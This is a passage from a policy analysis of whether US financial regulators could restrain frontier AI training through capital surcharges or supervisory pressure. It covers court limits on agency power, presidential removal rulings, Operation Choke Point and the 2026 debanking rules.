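*L = π² + λ(y − ŷ)² + φ(c − ĉ)²*,

where *π* is inflation, *y* is output, *c* is the bank's estimate of borrowing by companies, and *ŷ* and *ĉ* are the normal levels of output and borrowing. The weights *λ* and *φ* reflect how much it cares about output and borrowing compared with inflation. To penalize polluters, the bank treats their debt as larger than it is by an amount *B*. It treats cleaner companies' debt as smaller by an amount *G*. Its estimate of normal borrowing is then wrong by *Ω(B − G)*, where *Ω* measures how far it follows the government's wishes on climate.

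If the penalty is larger than the allowance, the bank believes that companies have borrowed too much and tightens its lending rules. Output falls. The bank loosens monetary policy to compensate, but the public expects this, so inflation rises without any gain in output. With Masciandaro and Russo's illustrative values, where normal output and borrowing are both 10, a net penalty of 1 leaves output about 0.44 too low, borrowing about 0.74 too low, and inflation about 0.53 above its target of zero.

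The central bank reaches its targets on average only if it ignores the government's climate wishes or sets the penalty and the allowance exactly equal. If it imposes a net penalty, it misses its targets and still cannot be sure of reducing pollution. Lower output reduces emissions, but looser monetary policy and tighter lending rules can have opposite effects on output. The bank can have a larger effect on the climate only by missing its targets by more. Masciandaro and Russo conclude that only highly independent central banks with an exceptional ability to calibrate their tools should consider such a policy, and they expect its climate benefits to be limited.

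Part of this result comes from the model's setup, in which the central bank has no separate climate instrument and pursues its climate aim by misjudging how much companies have borrowed. A central bank with an openly stated goal and a dedicated charge might do better. But the setup fairly represents officials who pursue a new goal while claiming to apply the old rules, as supervisors would if they exaggerated the credit risk of AI loans for the sake of safety.

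Masciandaro and Russo also warn that central banks may be unable to tell debt that funds clean projects from debt that funds polluting ones, and have little authority to check what companies outside finance do with the money. Companies would have a strong incentive to present polluting projects as clean. AI laboratories could likewise relabel ordinary development as safety research if such research were exempt from a charge.

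### Acting with a poor tool when a better one is blocked

Supporters of financial restraint can accept all this and still argue for acting. They can say that if Congress will not limit dangerous training runs, a regulator should compare a credit charge with doing nothing rather than with a training limit. Economists call this second-best reasoning. Suppose a training limit would have a net benefit of $90 billion and a credit charge only $5 billion. If the limit is impossible, rejecting the charge because it is inferior forgoes $5 billion.

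This argument holds only if the poor tool does more good than harm, which regulators could not easily check for AI. It also assumes that using the poor tool does not make the good one less likely. Critics reply that using the poor tool rewards legislators for inaction. A member of Congress who would rather not vote on AI can say that regulators are dealing with it, and the laboratories can say the same when they lobby against a law.

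The harm from this reply can outweigh the benefit of acting. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that Congress will pass the training limit, which would bring $90 billion in benefits and end the charge. Without the charge, the expected benefit is $27 billion. If the charge does not affect Congress, it adds $5 billion in the 70 percent of cases where no law passes, which raises the total to $30.5 billion. But if the charge takes pressure off Congress and lowers the chance of a law to 20 percent, the total is only $22 billion, less than if the regulator had not acted.

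A clumsy charge that raised costs for popular services might instead push Congress to write a better law, or to take away the regulator's powers. Nobody can predict this well, and a bank supervisor has no special skill at it. A credit charge would also do little in an emergency, because it discourages data centers that would open a year or more later.

Second-best reasoning is easier to accept from a legislature than from a regulator. If Congress had the votes for a charge on AI loans but not for a limit on training, it would be choosing the weaker tool itself, and voters would know whom to blame for the costs. Tinbergen lists credit policy among the short-term measures that governments can revise fairly easily, unlike the basic organization of the economy. Congress could therefore correct a badly designed charge, but developers who expected Congress to remove it might postpone their projects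 until then.

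## Limits that courts and presidents set on US agencies

A US regulator that made AI loans more expensive without waiting for Congress would probably have to defend the decision in court. Suppose the Fed, the OCC and the FDIC jointly raise the risk weight from 100 to 200 percent on any bank loan that finances the training of a frontier model. Under the earlier assumptions about capital ratios and the cost of equity, the increase would cost a bank $8.4 million a year on a $1 billion loan.

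The agencies could justify this rule by saying that they want fewer large training runs because frontier models may severely harm the public. That justification would probably fail in court. The rule might well survive if the agencies instead published data showing that banks lose more on these loans than on other corporate loans.

### What "adequate capital" allows

A judge would first ask what power Congress gave the agencies. In *Chevron* (1984), the Supreme Court told judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. This rule, known as *Chevron* deference, lasted 40 years. Under it, the agencies could have argued that "safe and sound" was vague enough to include safety from AI, and the judge would have asked only whether that reading was reasonable.

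The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may consider an agency's reading, but they don't have to adopt it.

Agencies still have discretion after *Loper Bright* where Congress deliberately leaves them a choice, for example by telling them to do what is "appropriate" or "reasonable". The judge must then decide how far the discretion extends and whether the agency used it rationally. The Supreme Court applied the same principle to the president in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), holding that courts decide the limits of a choice that Congress has left to him.

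Congress gave bank regulators broad discretion over capital. A 1983 law requires them to make banks maintain "adequate capital" and lets them set whatever minimum they think necessary or appropriate for a particular bank. Congress passed it the same year a federal appeals court threw out a capital order against a Texas bank. In 1991 the same court held that judges could not review such an order, because the law gave them no standard to apply. Agencies have less freedom when Congress is more specific. In August 2025 a judge in North Dakota relied on *Loper Bright* to strike down the Fed's limit on debit-card fees, finding that it let banks recover costs that Congress had excluded. He left the limit in force during an appeal.

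Agencies' discretion over capital is still limited to protecting banks from losses. In 1981 an appeals court considered the case of a savings association that had calculated interest in a way its loan contracts did not allow. Regulators called this unsafe and unsound because customers might sue or lose confidence. The court disagreed, holding that the phrase covers only practices with a "reasonably direct effect" on an institution's financial soundness. The safety version of the surcharge has an even weaker connection to soundness, since the agencies would not claim that the loans endangered banks.

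### When a question is major

The safety version would also run into the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress for agency decisions of vast economic or political significance. The Supreme Court first used that name in a majority opinion in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to base certain limits for power plants on the "best system of emission reduction". The agency had normally taken this to mean equipment or methods that made a plant run more cleanly, but in 2015 it decided that a "system" could include moving production from coal plants to gas, wind and solar. It expected coal's share of US electricity to fall from 38 percent to 27 percent by 2030.

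The Court held, by six votes to three, that Congress had not clearly given the EPA this power. The agency had relied on a rarely used provision, and Congress had repeatedly declined to pass similar programs. The majority also doubted that Congress would let an agency with no special expertise in electricity generation decide how the country should produce its power. Bank supervisors have even less expertise in how fast a laboratory can safely train a model than the EPA has in electricity generation.

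*Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) concerned a law that lets the education secretary "waive or modify" student-aid rules in a national emergency. The secretary cited the pandemic to justify a plan to cancel up to $20,000 of debt per eligible borrower, at an estimated cost of $430 billion. The same six justices held that "modify" meant modest changes, and noted that no earlier secretary had claimed such a power. Amy Coney Barrett compared the doctrine to a common-sense reading of instructions to a babysitter. Parents who give her a credit card and tell her to make sure the children have fun have not authorized an overnight trip to an amusement park.

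An agency can therefore trigger the doctrine by claiming a new and far-reaching power under an old law, especially outside its usual field. Two rulings from January 2022 show how the field matters. The Court blocked a federal workplace-safety agency from requiring about 84 million workers to get vaccinated against COVID-19 or take weekly tests, because Congress had told the agency to address workplace dangers, not public health in general. On the same day, it let the health department require vaccination for staff at hospitals that take federal insurance money, because protecting patients was already part of the department's job. A bank supervisor who restricted AI loans to protect the public from AI would resemble the workplace agency, while one who did so to protect banks would resemble the health department.

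### How the tariff case changed the doctrine

Presidents also need clear authority from Congress. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six Supreme Court justices held that a 1977 emergency law does not authorize tariffs. The law allows the president to "regulate" imports in response to foreign threats, and Donald Trump had used it to put tariffs on goods from nearly every country. Its long list of powers does not mention raising revenue, and the government could not name any other statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax.

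The six justices in the majority did not agree on the doctrine. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) describes a Court split into three camps. Chief Justice John Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Barrett relied on the doctrine and gave weight to the fact that no president had used the law for tariffs in half a century. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought ordinary interpretation was enough. Brett Kavanaugh, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito dissented.

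The law firm Venable (2026) points to an unresolved dispute over whether the major questions doctrine strictly requires clear language or is just one interpretive tool among several. The law professors Amar and Mazzone (2026) write in *The Future of the “Major Questions Doctrine” and Executive Power* that the justices' debate about the doctrine's legitimacy and scope may be the ruling's most lasting part. An analysis in the legal publication Lawfare suggests that the doctrine could prove more fragile than the result implies.

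The split probably matters less for the AI surcharge, because the three dissenters had all voted to apply the major questions doctrine to power plants and student debt, which are domestic matters like bank lending. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Roberts Court Rejects Trump's Tariffs* (2026) counts four separate opinions that embrace the doctrine, though in different ways. Kagan's group is less predictable because, although it tends to give agencies more room, a justice who rejects the doctrine could still decide that the power to require "adequate capital" does not extend to reducing training runs.

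Supporters of the safety version would probably call AI an emergency, but Roberts accepted no exception for emergency laws. According to SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026), he suggested that courts should be skeptical when officials cite alleged emergencies to take powers reserved for Congress. Only two other justices joined that part of his opinion, but the student-debt plan had also failed despite a declared emergency.

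The agencies' best reply would be that the surcharge is too small to count as major. If banks held $200 billion of the affected loans, the surcharge would cost them about $1.7 billion a year, far less than the student-debt plan. But significance can be political as well as economic, and the agencies would have announced that they were setting the pace of a new technology. A surcharge small enough to look like a technical adjustment would also hardly slow AI, so the agencies would need one large enough to look like a major question.

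Congress could remove the difficulty with one sentence of legislation allowing the agencies to raise capital requirements on AI loans to reduce severe harm to the public. That sentence would not be enough for the selective credit charge in the previous section if the government collected the fee, because the charge would then resemble a tax. A capital surcharge avoids that problem because it raises no money for the Treasury.

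The doctrine constrains officials of both parties. *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs* (King, Farah and Clark, 2026) notes that conservatives had used it against environmental policies before it helped defeat Trump's tariffs. A court could apply it to an AI surcharge without deciding whether AI is dangerous.

### The surcharge as a credit rule

The credit version relies on an existing power. US regulators have assigned different risk weights to different types of loan since the late 1980s. In 2015 they began to apply a higher weight, 150 percent, to certain risky loans for buying, developing or building commercial property. Congress narrowed the category in 2018 but let regulators keep the higher weight.

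The agencies would still have to explain their rules. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a court can set aside a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Supreme Court said in 1983 that a rule fails this test if, among other things, the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. A rule justified by AI safety would probably fail on the first ground alone, while the fate of a rule justified by credit risk would depend on the evidence.

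Suppose the data show that banks lose 60 percent of a defaulted frontier loan and 40 percent of an ordinary corporate loan, while the two default equally often. In the international formula for banks that use their own risk models, required capital rises in proportion to the share lost. The evidence therefore supports a weight of

*100 percent × 60 / 40 = 150 percent*,

and the agencies have chosen 200. They might justify the difference by showing that AI borrowers depend on the same few customers and would default together. If they had no such explanation, a judge could send the rule back to them.

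The agencies would not need perfect data. In 2021 the Supreme Court let the Federal Communications Commission relax limits on media ownership despite thin evidence about the effects, because the law does not generally require agencies to do their own studies. But in 2016 a federal judge canceled the Oversight Council's designation of the insurer MetLife, partly because the Council had assumed that MetLife might fail but had not assessed how likely this was. The judge also faulted the Council for refusing to consider what the designation would cost the company. The government dropped its appeal in 2018.

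The surcharge's wording would also be a problem, because it applies to loans that finance frontier training, while a lender's losses depend on the tenant's finances and the resale value of the chips. A loan to a data center that runs ordinary business software on the same chips, for an equally weak tenant, would be just as risky, and a judge would want to know why the agencies had left it out. A rule based on credit risk would probably cover both loans, and so would also apply to many that AI safety advocates have no reason to discourage.

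Judges also consider only the reasons an agency gave when it acted. If the agencies adopted the safety version and lost in court, they could not save it with new data on defaults. They would have to start over with a new proposal and another round of public comment.

### When the stated reason is not the real one

Officials who knew all this might adopt the credit version because they feared AI. The leading case on pretext is *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Wilbur Ross, the commerce secretary, wanted to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census and said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal documents showed that he had wanted the question long before anyone mentioned that law, and that his staff had looked for an agency willing to request it.

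The Supreme Court accepted that the commerce secretary had the power to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census and that the evidence could support doing so. Five justices still ruled against him because his explanation seemed "contrived". He could in principle have tried again with an honest reason, but the forms had to go to the printer, and the government gave up within weeks.

The credit version could similarly fail in court, even with good data, if emails showed that officials had first decided to slow AI and then asked their economists to find losses that would justify a surcharge. Such evidence is hard to get because courts normally look only at the official record and allow a search for hidden motives only after a strong showing of bad faith.

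The Court said in the census case that a decision is not unlawful just because politics influenced it or the official had other, unstated reasons. A supervisor who worried about defaults, and also privately welcomed slower AI development, could lawfully adopt a surcharge that the credit data supported. The risk is that opponents would search the supervisor's past statements about AI for signs that the credit data was a secondary reason.

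### Congress's veto, and pressure that leaves no rule

Congress can still overturn a rule that survives in court by using the Congressional Review Act, which had also threatened the guidance on leveraged loans. Senators cannot filibuster a resolution under the Act. A rule that costs the economy at least $100 million a year usually cannot take effect for 60 days. The AI surcharge would cost that much once it covered about $12 billion of loans. The Act exempts the Fed's rules on monetary policy but not its capital rules.

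A president who supported the surcharge could veto the resolution, so the surcharge is most at risk after an election, when a new Congress can review rules that agencies finished in the last months of the old one. In May 2025 Trump signed a resolution canceling a limit on overdraft fees that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had adopted the previous December. After such a resolution, an agency may not issue a rule in "substantially the same" form unless a later law allows it. If Congress canceled the safety version, the agencies might be unable to adopt the credit version, even if the loans later turned out to be bad. Courts have rarely had to decide when two rules are substantially the same.

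Supervisors can avoid most of these tests by not writing a rule. Courts generally review only "final" agency action, meaning a completed decision with legal consequences. Examiners' questions about a bank's AI loans rarely qualify, and neither do letters asking managers to reconsider their lending limits. A bank can appeal within the agency, but its managers may hesitate to antagonize the people who will inspect it again next year. Confidentiality rules also prevent the bank from publishing the letter, so an AI company that loses its loan may never learn why. The company might sue if officials had pressured the bank to punish it for its speech, as the National Rifle Association alleged in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), but a dispute about computing power would not obviously support such a claim.

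Banks are more willing to sue as a group than alone. In December 2024 several business and banking associations challenged the Fed's stress tests, arguing that it should have asked for public comment on its models and scenarios. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish the models and seek comment on both. This would make it harder for the Fed to include an AI collapse in a stress scenario without the public knowing.

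### Which regulators the president can direct

An agency's leaders also have to consider what the president wants. In February 2025 Trump ordered independent agencies to send significant draft rules to the White House for review and to follow the legal interpretations of the president and the attorney general. The order exempts the Fed's monetary policy but covers its supervision and regulation of banks, which would include a capital surcharge on AI loans.

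President Trump then won much more control over independent agencies in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). In March 2025 he had fired Rebecca Slaughter and another Democrat from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), telling them that their service did not fit his administration's priorities. By law, he could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The ABA Journal describes the firings as part of a broader campaign to replace leaders of independent agencies with loyalists. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Trump and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected such officials. The majority held that writing binding rules, deciding cases in-house and suing companies are executive powers, so the president must be able to dismiss the people who use them.

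The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove members of dozens of similar commissions without cause. The reasoning seems to cover the SEC and the FDIC, which both write rules and enforce them. Tucker counted the FDIC as independent, but after *Slaughter* it probably no longer is in the sense he meant.

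The Fed is the exception. In August 2025 Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, over allegations of mortgage fraud. In *Cook*, decided on the same day as *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court let her stay in office while her lawsuit continued. By five votes to four, it held that Congress may protect Fed governors from removal without cause, because the Fed follows the tradition of the early national banks, which politicians did not control. It also held that the president must tell a governor the evidence and allow a response. The ruling is interim, and Trump may still be able to remove Cook if the facts support the charges.

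| Body | Can the president dismiss its leaders at will? | Does the February 2025 order cover its rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve Board | No, only for cause | Bank regulation, yes; monetary policy, no |
| OCC | Yes, if he gives the Senate his reasons | Yes |
| FDIC | Very probably, after *Slaughter* | Yes |
| SEC | Very probably, after *Slaughter* | Yes |
| Oversight Council | Its chair, the Treasury Secretary, yes | Not directly, but it covers most of the member agencies |

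The Fed's exception is hard to reconcile with the rule. Just Security's *The Federal Reserve Exception to the Slaughter Rule* quotes the two opinions side by side, starting with the statement in *Slaughter* that an agency uses executive power whenever it executes a congressional mandate against private parties. Imposing a capital surcharge would fit that description. Thomas, who dissented in *Cook*, pointed out that the Fed writes binding rules, fines people and bans them from banking, none of which the early national banks could do. According to Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026), it remains an important question how much executive power the Fed can use while its governors are protected from removal without cause.

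In a footnote, the majority upheld the Fed with its existing enforcement powers, but did not suggest that Congress could give it new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". The credit version of the surcharge uses a power that the Fed already has, but a new power to restrain AI for public safety would be very far from monetary policy. The footnote doesn't bar Congress from granting that power, but governors who used it might lose their protection from dismissal, at least for that work. Critics of mandate creep have long warned that central banks with wider goals could lose their independence for political reasons, and in the United States the Fed could now lose it for legal reasons too.

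### What a president who favors AI means for the surcharge

The present administration has refused to restrain AI. In January 2025 Trump made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and his AI Action Plan that July called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy". If a comptroller or an FDIC chair proposed the safety version, the White House would probably stop it during review and could fire the official. The Oversight Council needs the Treasury Secretary's vote to place a private lender under Fed supervision.

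The credit version is less obviously contrary to the president's policy, since a government that wants more data centers may also want banks to survive if some data centers fail. The OCC warned banks about AI infrastructure loans in November 2026, even though the president can dismiss its head. But a warning costs banks much less than a surcharge, and the agencies were proposing to lower capital requirements that year.

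The Fed could act without the others, because it sets capital requirements for the companies that own the largest banks. If its board refused to send the surcharge to the White House, it is unclear what the president could do. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the justices left "cause" largely undefined, beyond setting a substantial threshold that depends partly on how serious the misconduct is. Nobody knows whether defying an executive order on bank regulation would meet that threshold, and the board has shown no interest in testing it.

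Presidential control also answers much of the democratic objection to unelected regulators slowing AI through finance. A future president who had campaigned on slowing AI could direct the OCC, the FDIC and the SEC to help, and voters would know whom to hold responsible. But the agencies would still lack the legal authority, because a president can direct them only within the powers that Congress gave them. The tariff case is a warning, since an elected president had adopted that policy openly and still lost.

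A policy that depends on the president can also end with the next election. The usual way to make a commitment to such a policy credible is to assign it to an agency whose leaders the president cannot fire, but after *Slaughter* Congress probably cannot create one with power to write and enforce rules on AI. The Congressional Research Service lists weaker safeguards Congress could still use, such as requiring a minimum number of members to be present or a supermajority to approve a decision. A supermajority rule would make it harder for a president's appointees to repeal a limit on AI, but it would make the limit just as hard to adopt.

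## Operation Choke Point and the backlash against debanking

Supervisors who act without writing a rule avoid most of the legal checks on rules, and US bank supervisors have used this freedom against industries they disliked. Critics call the result debanking, in which a bank closes a customer's account, or refuses an account or credit, for reasons other than the customer's financial risk. The best-documented cases involve payday lenders, which make small, expensive loans due on the borrower's next payday. Officials could use the same methods to discourage banks from serving AI developers, although the present administration has forbidden many of these methods.

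### How a hint ends a business relationship

In October 2012 an FDIC examiner in Chicago noticed that one bank had an unusual number of returned electronic payments. Nearly all involved a payday lender whose payments the bank processed. Examiners visited in December, found reasonable controls against fraud and recommended some improvements. The Chicago office still decided to get the bank to drop the lender. The FDIC Office of Inspector General's *The FDIC's Role in Operation Choke Point and Supervisory Approach to Institutions* (2015) reconstructs what happened next from emails and interviews.

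In February 2013 a field supervisor told the bank's managers that the main concern was reputation risk, the danger that a customer will make the public think badly of the bank. The supervisor's best evidence was an F rating from the Better Business Bureau, a private organization that rates companies. A week later the regional office wrote to the bank's board that it generally found payday-related activities "unacceptable for an insured depository institution". A consultant the bank hired found no significant risk, and the state regulator had no objection to the relationship. In June the bank gave in. The next day the supervisor told a colleague that they had succeeded through "moral persuasion", and added that "from a legal perspective we don't have much of a position, if any".

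The lender had no order to challenge, because the FDIC had not issued one and the bank had formally made its own decision. The bank could have refused, but a customer is often worth less than a supervisor's goodwill. A bank will drop a customer if

*p × C > m*,

where *m* is the yearly profit from the customer, *p* the chance that keeping it leads to trouble that year, and *C* the cost of the trouble. Suppose the customer earns the bank $200,000 a year, and managers see a 5 percent chance of a bad rating that would delay a merger at a cost of $10 million. The expected cost is $500,000, so they drop the customer even though they think the supervisor would probably do nothing.

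Despite the same hint, the bank would keep a borrower that earned it $5 million a year. Quiet pressure on AI lending would therefore tend to hurt small developers and spare the largest. According to the National Law Review's *OCC Final Report on Debanking Focuses on Subjective Risk Practices*, the OCC saw a similar pattern at the nine largest national banks, where restrictive policies may have hurt smaller businesses most while exceptions preserved lucrative relationships.

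The FDIC had pressed banks more openly before. In February 2006 it wrote to 11 banks that made payday loans, and by August all 11 had stopped, although one of the letters identified no fault in the bank's program. It later pushed three banks to stop lending against customers' expected tax refunds. In one case it sent hundreds of examiners on unannounced visits to 250 tax preparers in 36 states. The FDIC Office of Inspector General concluded that the agency had acted within its broad legal powers but had not always followed its own written policy. Such pressure can therefore be lawful but hard to defend as legitimate.

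### The case for Operation Choke Point

In November 2012, Justice Department lawyers proposed Operation Choke Point, a program to fight fraud through the banks that process fraudsters' payments. A fraudster who takes money from people's accounts needs access to a bank, and often gets it through a payment processor that serves many merchants. The bank can see warning signs because victims ask their own banks to reverse the payments. If prosecutors make that bank more careful, they may stop many frauds at once. In January 2014, for example, Four Oaks Bank in North Carolina agreed to pay $1.2 million. Prosecutors alleged that it had ignored hundreds of notices that people had not authorized the payments it was processing.

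The department issued 60 subpoenas between February and August 2013, and by July 2015 it had sued three banks. Many of the subpoenas came with copies of public FDIC guidance, in which a footnote named types of merchant that might pose a higher risk. An FDIC journal had published a longer list in 2011. Its 30 categories included Ponzi schemes alongside dating services, coin dealers, and sellers of firearms and tobacco.

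FDIC staff said they had meant the list as examples from the payments industry. Auditors checked the policies of six payments companies and confirmed that all but two of the categories were listed as high-risk or prohibited by at least one company. The Justice Department's ethics office found that the department's lawyers had not intended to discourage banks from serving lawful merchants. But a banker who received the guidance with a federal subpoena could reasonably have read the footnote as a list of customers to drop.

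### What the records show about the program

The House Oversight Committee's *The Department of Justice's "Operation Choke Point"* (2014) alleged that the department had created the program to "choke out" legal businesses that the administration found objectionable. The committee's second staff report, *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's (FDIC) Involvement in 'Operation Choke Point'* (2014), accused the FDIC of targeting legal industries and using its list to influence banks. The FDIC's auditors then examined 23 banks and interviewed staff, bankers and Justice Department officials. The auditors confirmed some of the allegations and rejected others.

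| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The Justice Department pursued banks suspected of helping fraudulent merchants | Documented in its subpoenas and lawsuits |
| The FDIC helped to run the program | Auditors called its role "inconsequential"; two FDIC lawyers spent about 50 hours on it between them |
| FDIC officials pressed banks to drop payday lenders | Documented in emails and letters |
| The FDIC used its list to force out gun dealers and other lawful merchants | Alleged; auditors found no such case at the 23 banks, though some bankers felt discouraged |
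| Officials acted from personal hostility | Disputed; one regional director wrote of being unable to stand payday lending, but auditors cleared five senior officials of pursuing personal agendas |

The auditors did not choose the 23 banks at random, and the FDIC kept no central record of its written warnings to banks about payday lenders' payments, so the auditors may have missed cases at other banks. They did learn how an official's dislike of an industry can spread through an agency. Three of the six regional directors believed that the FDIC's leaders had serious concerns about banks that helped payday lenders, and the Chicago director said he had acted on that belief. He also recalled an instruction from a senior official, who denied giving it.

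The FDIC removed the list in 2014 and told its staff that reputation risk alone could not justify ending a deposit account. The auditors pointed out that this policy did not explicitly cover credit, which matters more than a deposit account to a company building data centers. The Justice Department ended Operation Choke Point in August 2017 and called it misguided.

The payday lenders' trade group, the Community Financial Services Association, sued the federal bank regulators in June 2014. In September 2015 a judge dismissed its claims about rulemaking procedure but let it argue that regulators had denied lenders due process by damaging their reputations and causing them to lose bank accounts. The Green Sheet, a payments trade magazine, quotes the group's lawyer as saying that officials had deprived law-abiding Americans of their bank accounts and livelihoods. The group's exhibits included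 both House staff reports and the inspector general's audit (CFSA 2018).

The FDIC settled with the payday lenders in May 2019, after five years of litigation. It publicly acknowledged that some employees had treated them inconsistently with its policies, but the lenders got no ruling that the pressure was unlawful. An AI start-up that lost its bank would probably run out of money long before such a case ended.

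### Crypto firms after 2022

In the months after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, crypto companies complained that banks were closing their accounts under pressure from regulators. Their supporters called this "Operation Choke Point 2.0". The best evidence comes from FDIC letters. After the exchange Coinbase backed a lawsuit for public records, the FDIC released about two dozen of these letters in December 2024 and hundreds of pages of further documents in February 2025.

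In the letters, from 2022 and 2023, officials asked banks to pause crypto activities, or not expand them, while the FDIC reviewed those activities. The FDIC's inspector general reported in October 2023 that the agency set no deadline for these reviews, so a pause could last indefinitely. When Travis Hill, then the acting chair, released the documents, he said banks' requests had almost always met with resistance.

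Most of the letters concern services that banks wanted to offer themselves, such as letting customers buy bitcoin through the bank's app, so they are much weaker evidence that officials told banks to close crypto companies' accounts. Many founders say banks closed their accounts without explanation, but supervisory confidentiality makes the reason hard to establish. In January 2023 the Fed, the FDIC and the OCC said they neither prohibited nor discouraged banks from serving any type of customer. In the same statement they warned of serious risks from crypto, and a cautious banker might have paid more attention to the warning.

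Regulators also had a good financial reason for concern. Silvergate, a bank that specialized in crypto customers, lost about $8 billion of deposits in the last quarter of 2022 and announced in March 2023 that it would close. Officials who wanted to restrain lending to AI companies would also have real financial risks to cite, which would make their motives just as hard to judge.

### When pressure becomes unlawful coercion

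An official who uses banks to punish a customer's speech violates the Constitution. The leading case is *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran the New York department that regulates insurers and many banks. Her department was investigating illegal insurance programs that the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, had endorsed. According to the NRA, after a school shooting in February 2018 she told executives at Lloyd's, an insurance market, that she would go easier on other violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. In April she urged banks and insurers to consider the reputational risks of dealing with the NRA.

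The Supreme Court held unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. Officials may criticize a group and try to persuade banks to avoid it, but they may not threaten a bank, even implicitly, to make it punish someone else's speech. Judges can distinguish persuasion from threats by considering the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company felt threatened and whether the official mentioned consequences. Vullo could still enforce insurance law, but not to suppress the NRA's advocacy. In July 2025 an appeals court nevertheless threw out the claim for damages against her personally, because the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

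If a supervisor told banks to drop an AI laboratory because its chief executive had campaigned against regulation, the laboratory would have a strong claim under *Vullo*. A supervisor who objected only to the size of its training runs would be targeting conduct. The laboratory might reply that building a model is a form of speech, since some US courts have treated computer code as speech. But in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at an early stage of a lawsuit, that a chatbot's output was speech. A loan to buy chips is even less like speech, so *Vullo* would probably not protect most AI developers from pressure over safety.

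### What supervisors may no longer do

In August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*, that directed bank regulators to stop using reputation risk and to look for banks that had engaged in "politicized or unlawful debanking". According to Legal 500's *OCC Releases Report On Large Bank "Debanking Activities"* (2026), such debanking includes restricting services because of a customer's political or religious beliefs, or because of lawful business that the bank disfavors "for political reasons".

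In April 2026, the OCC and the FDIC adopted a joint rule that took effect on June 9. It bars them from criticizing a bank because of reputation risk or encouraging it to drop a customer on that basis (Federal Register, 2026). It also bars them from acting to discourage lawful business that their staff disfavor for political reasons. Comptroller Jonathan Gould says reputation risk had too often been a pretext for decisions unrelated to safety and soundness (Mondaq, *FDIC And OCC Finalize Rule Removing Reputation Risk From Most Supervisory Actions*).

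The agencies offer some evidence that supervisors lose little by giving up reputation risk. Once the OCC's analysts took account of banks' other ratings, its old ratings for reputation risk did not help predict which banks would fail. Opponents of the rule said that reputational damage had contributed to the bank failures of 2023. The agencies replied that depositors had lost confidence in those banks' finances, which supervisors may still consider.

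The Fed announced in 2025 that it would stop examining banks for reputation risk. In February 2026 it proposed its own rule, *Prohibition on Use of Reputation Risk or Other Supervisory Tools* (2026), but does not appear to have finalized it. The credit union regulator has also proposed one, according to Mondaq's *FDIC, OCC Adopt Debanking Final Rule*. In June the bank regulators removed references to reputation risk from more of their shared documents (Federal Reserve's *Agencies remove additional references to reputation risk* (2026)).

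Under the joint rule, an examiner may not tell a bank to drop an AI laboratory because the public fears its models, or invent a credit concern to achieve the same result. The rule also prohibits raising one bank's capital requirement to discourage it from lending to the laboratory. The agencies would treat weak justifications, or different treatment of similar borrowers, as signs of a hidden motive. They would be especially suspicious of a measure that cut a business off from banking completely, since financial risks are rarely high enough everywhere to require that.

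An official who openly cited AI safety could deny having a political reason, but would still need a legal basis for the pressure.

Supervisors can still act on ordinary financial risk. In the agencies' example, an examiner may criticize a bank that has too many loans to one industry and poor controls over that risk, even if the criticism leads the bank to lend less to that industry. The OCC's November 2026 warning about loans for AI infrastructure is therefore compatible with the rule.

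The rule does little for customers whose banks close their accounts without explanation. Some commenters wanted banks to be required to give reasons in writing, but the agencies declined because the rule governs only the agencies' own conduct.

### Whether a bank could refuse an AI developer

The joint rule also leaves banks free to choose their customers, so a bank that thought frontier AI too dangerous to finance could refuse every laboratory without violating it. The executive order makes refusal riskier, because a regulator might call it political. The order does not itself make such a refusal illegal, but the OCC now considers a bank's record on debanking when that is relevant to an application, for example to expand. A bank planning a merger would therefore have reason to hesitate before refusing the laboratories.

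The OCC published its review of the nine largest banks on October 14, 2026. Gould called the findings "irrefutable evidence" of discrimination, according to *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026). The review does not claim that the banks necessarily broke the law. It lists restricted industries including Arctic oil and gas, coal, firearms, tobacco and digital assets. The list does not include AI, but it is not exhaustive. The Legal 500 article reports that the OCC is considering a rule against discrimination over political or religious beliefs. As described, the rule would not clearly cover a refusal to finance AI.

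State fair-access laws are the greatest obstacle to a bank refusing a customer. Florida and Tennessee require the banks they cover to judge customers by quantitative, impartial and risk-based standards, and both laws apply to decisions based on a customer's industry. Tennessee's law covers only the largest institutions. Idaho has a similar law. According to the National Law Review, the OCC thinks state laws like these probably prompted banks to change their policies.

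A bank in one of these states could probably refuse to lend to an AI developer that might not repay, but not to one whose models it simply considered dangerous to the public. The bank would also struggle to cite that danger as a financial reason to refuse, because an unlikely catastrophe adds so little to a lender's expected loss that it would justify a slightly higher interest rate but hardly a refusal. National banks might argue that federal law overrides these state laws, and courts have not settled the question.

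### What the next administration could do

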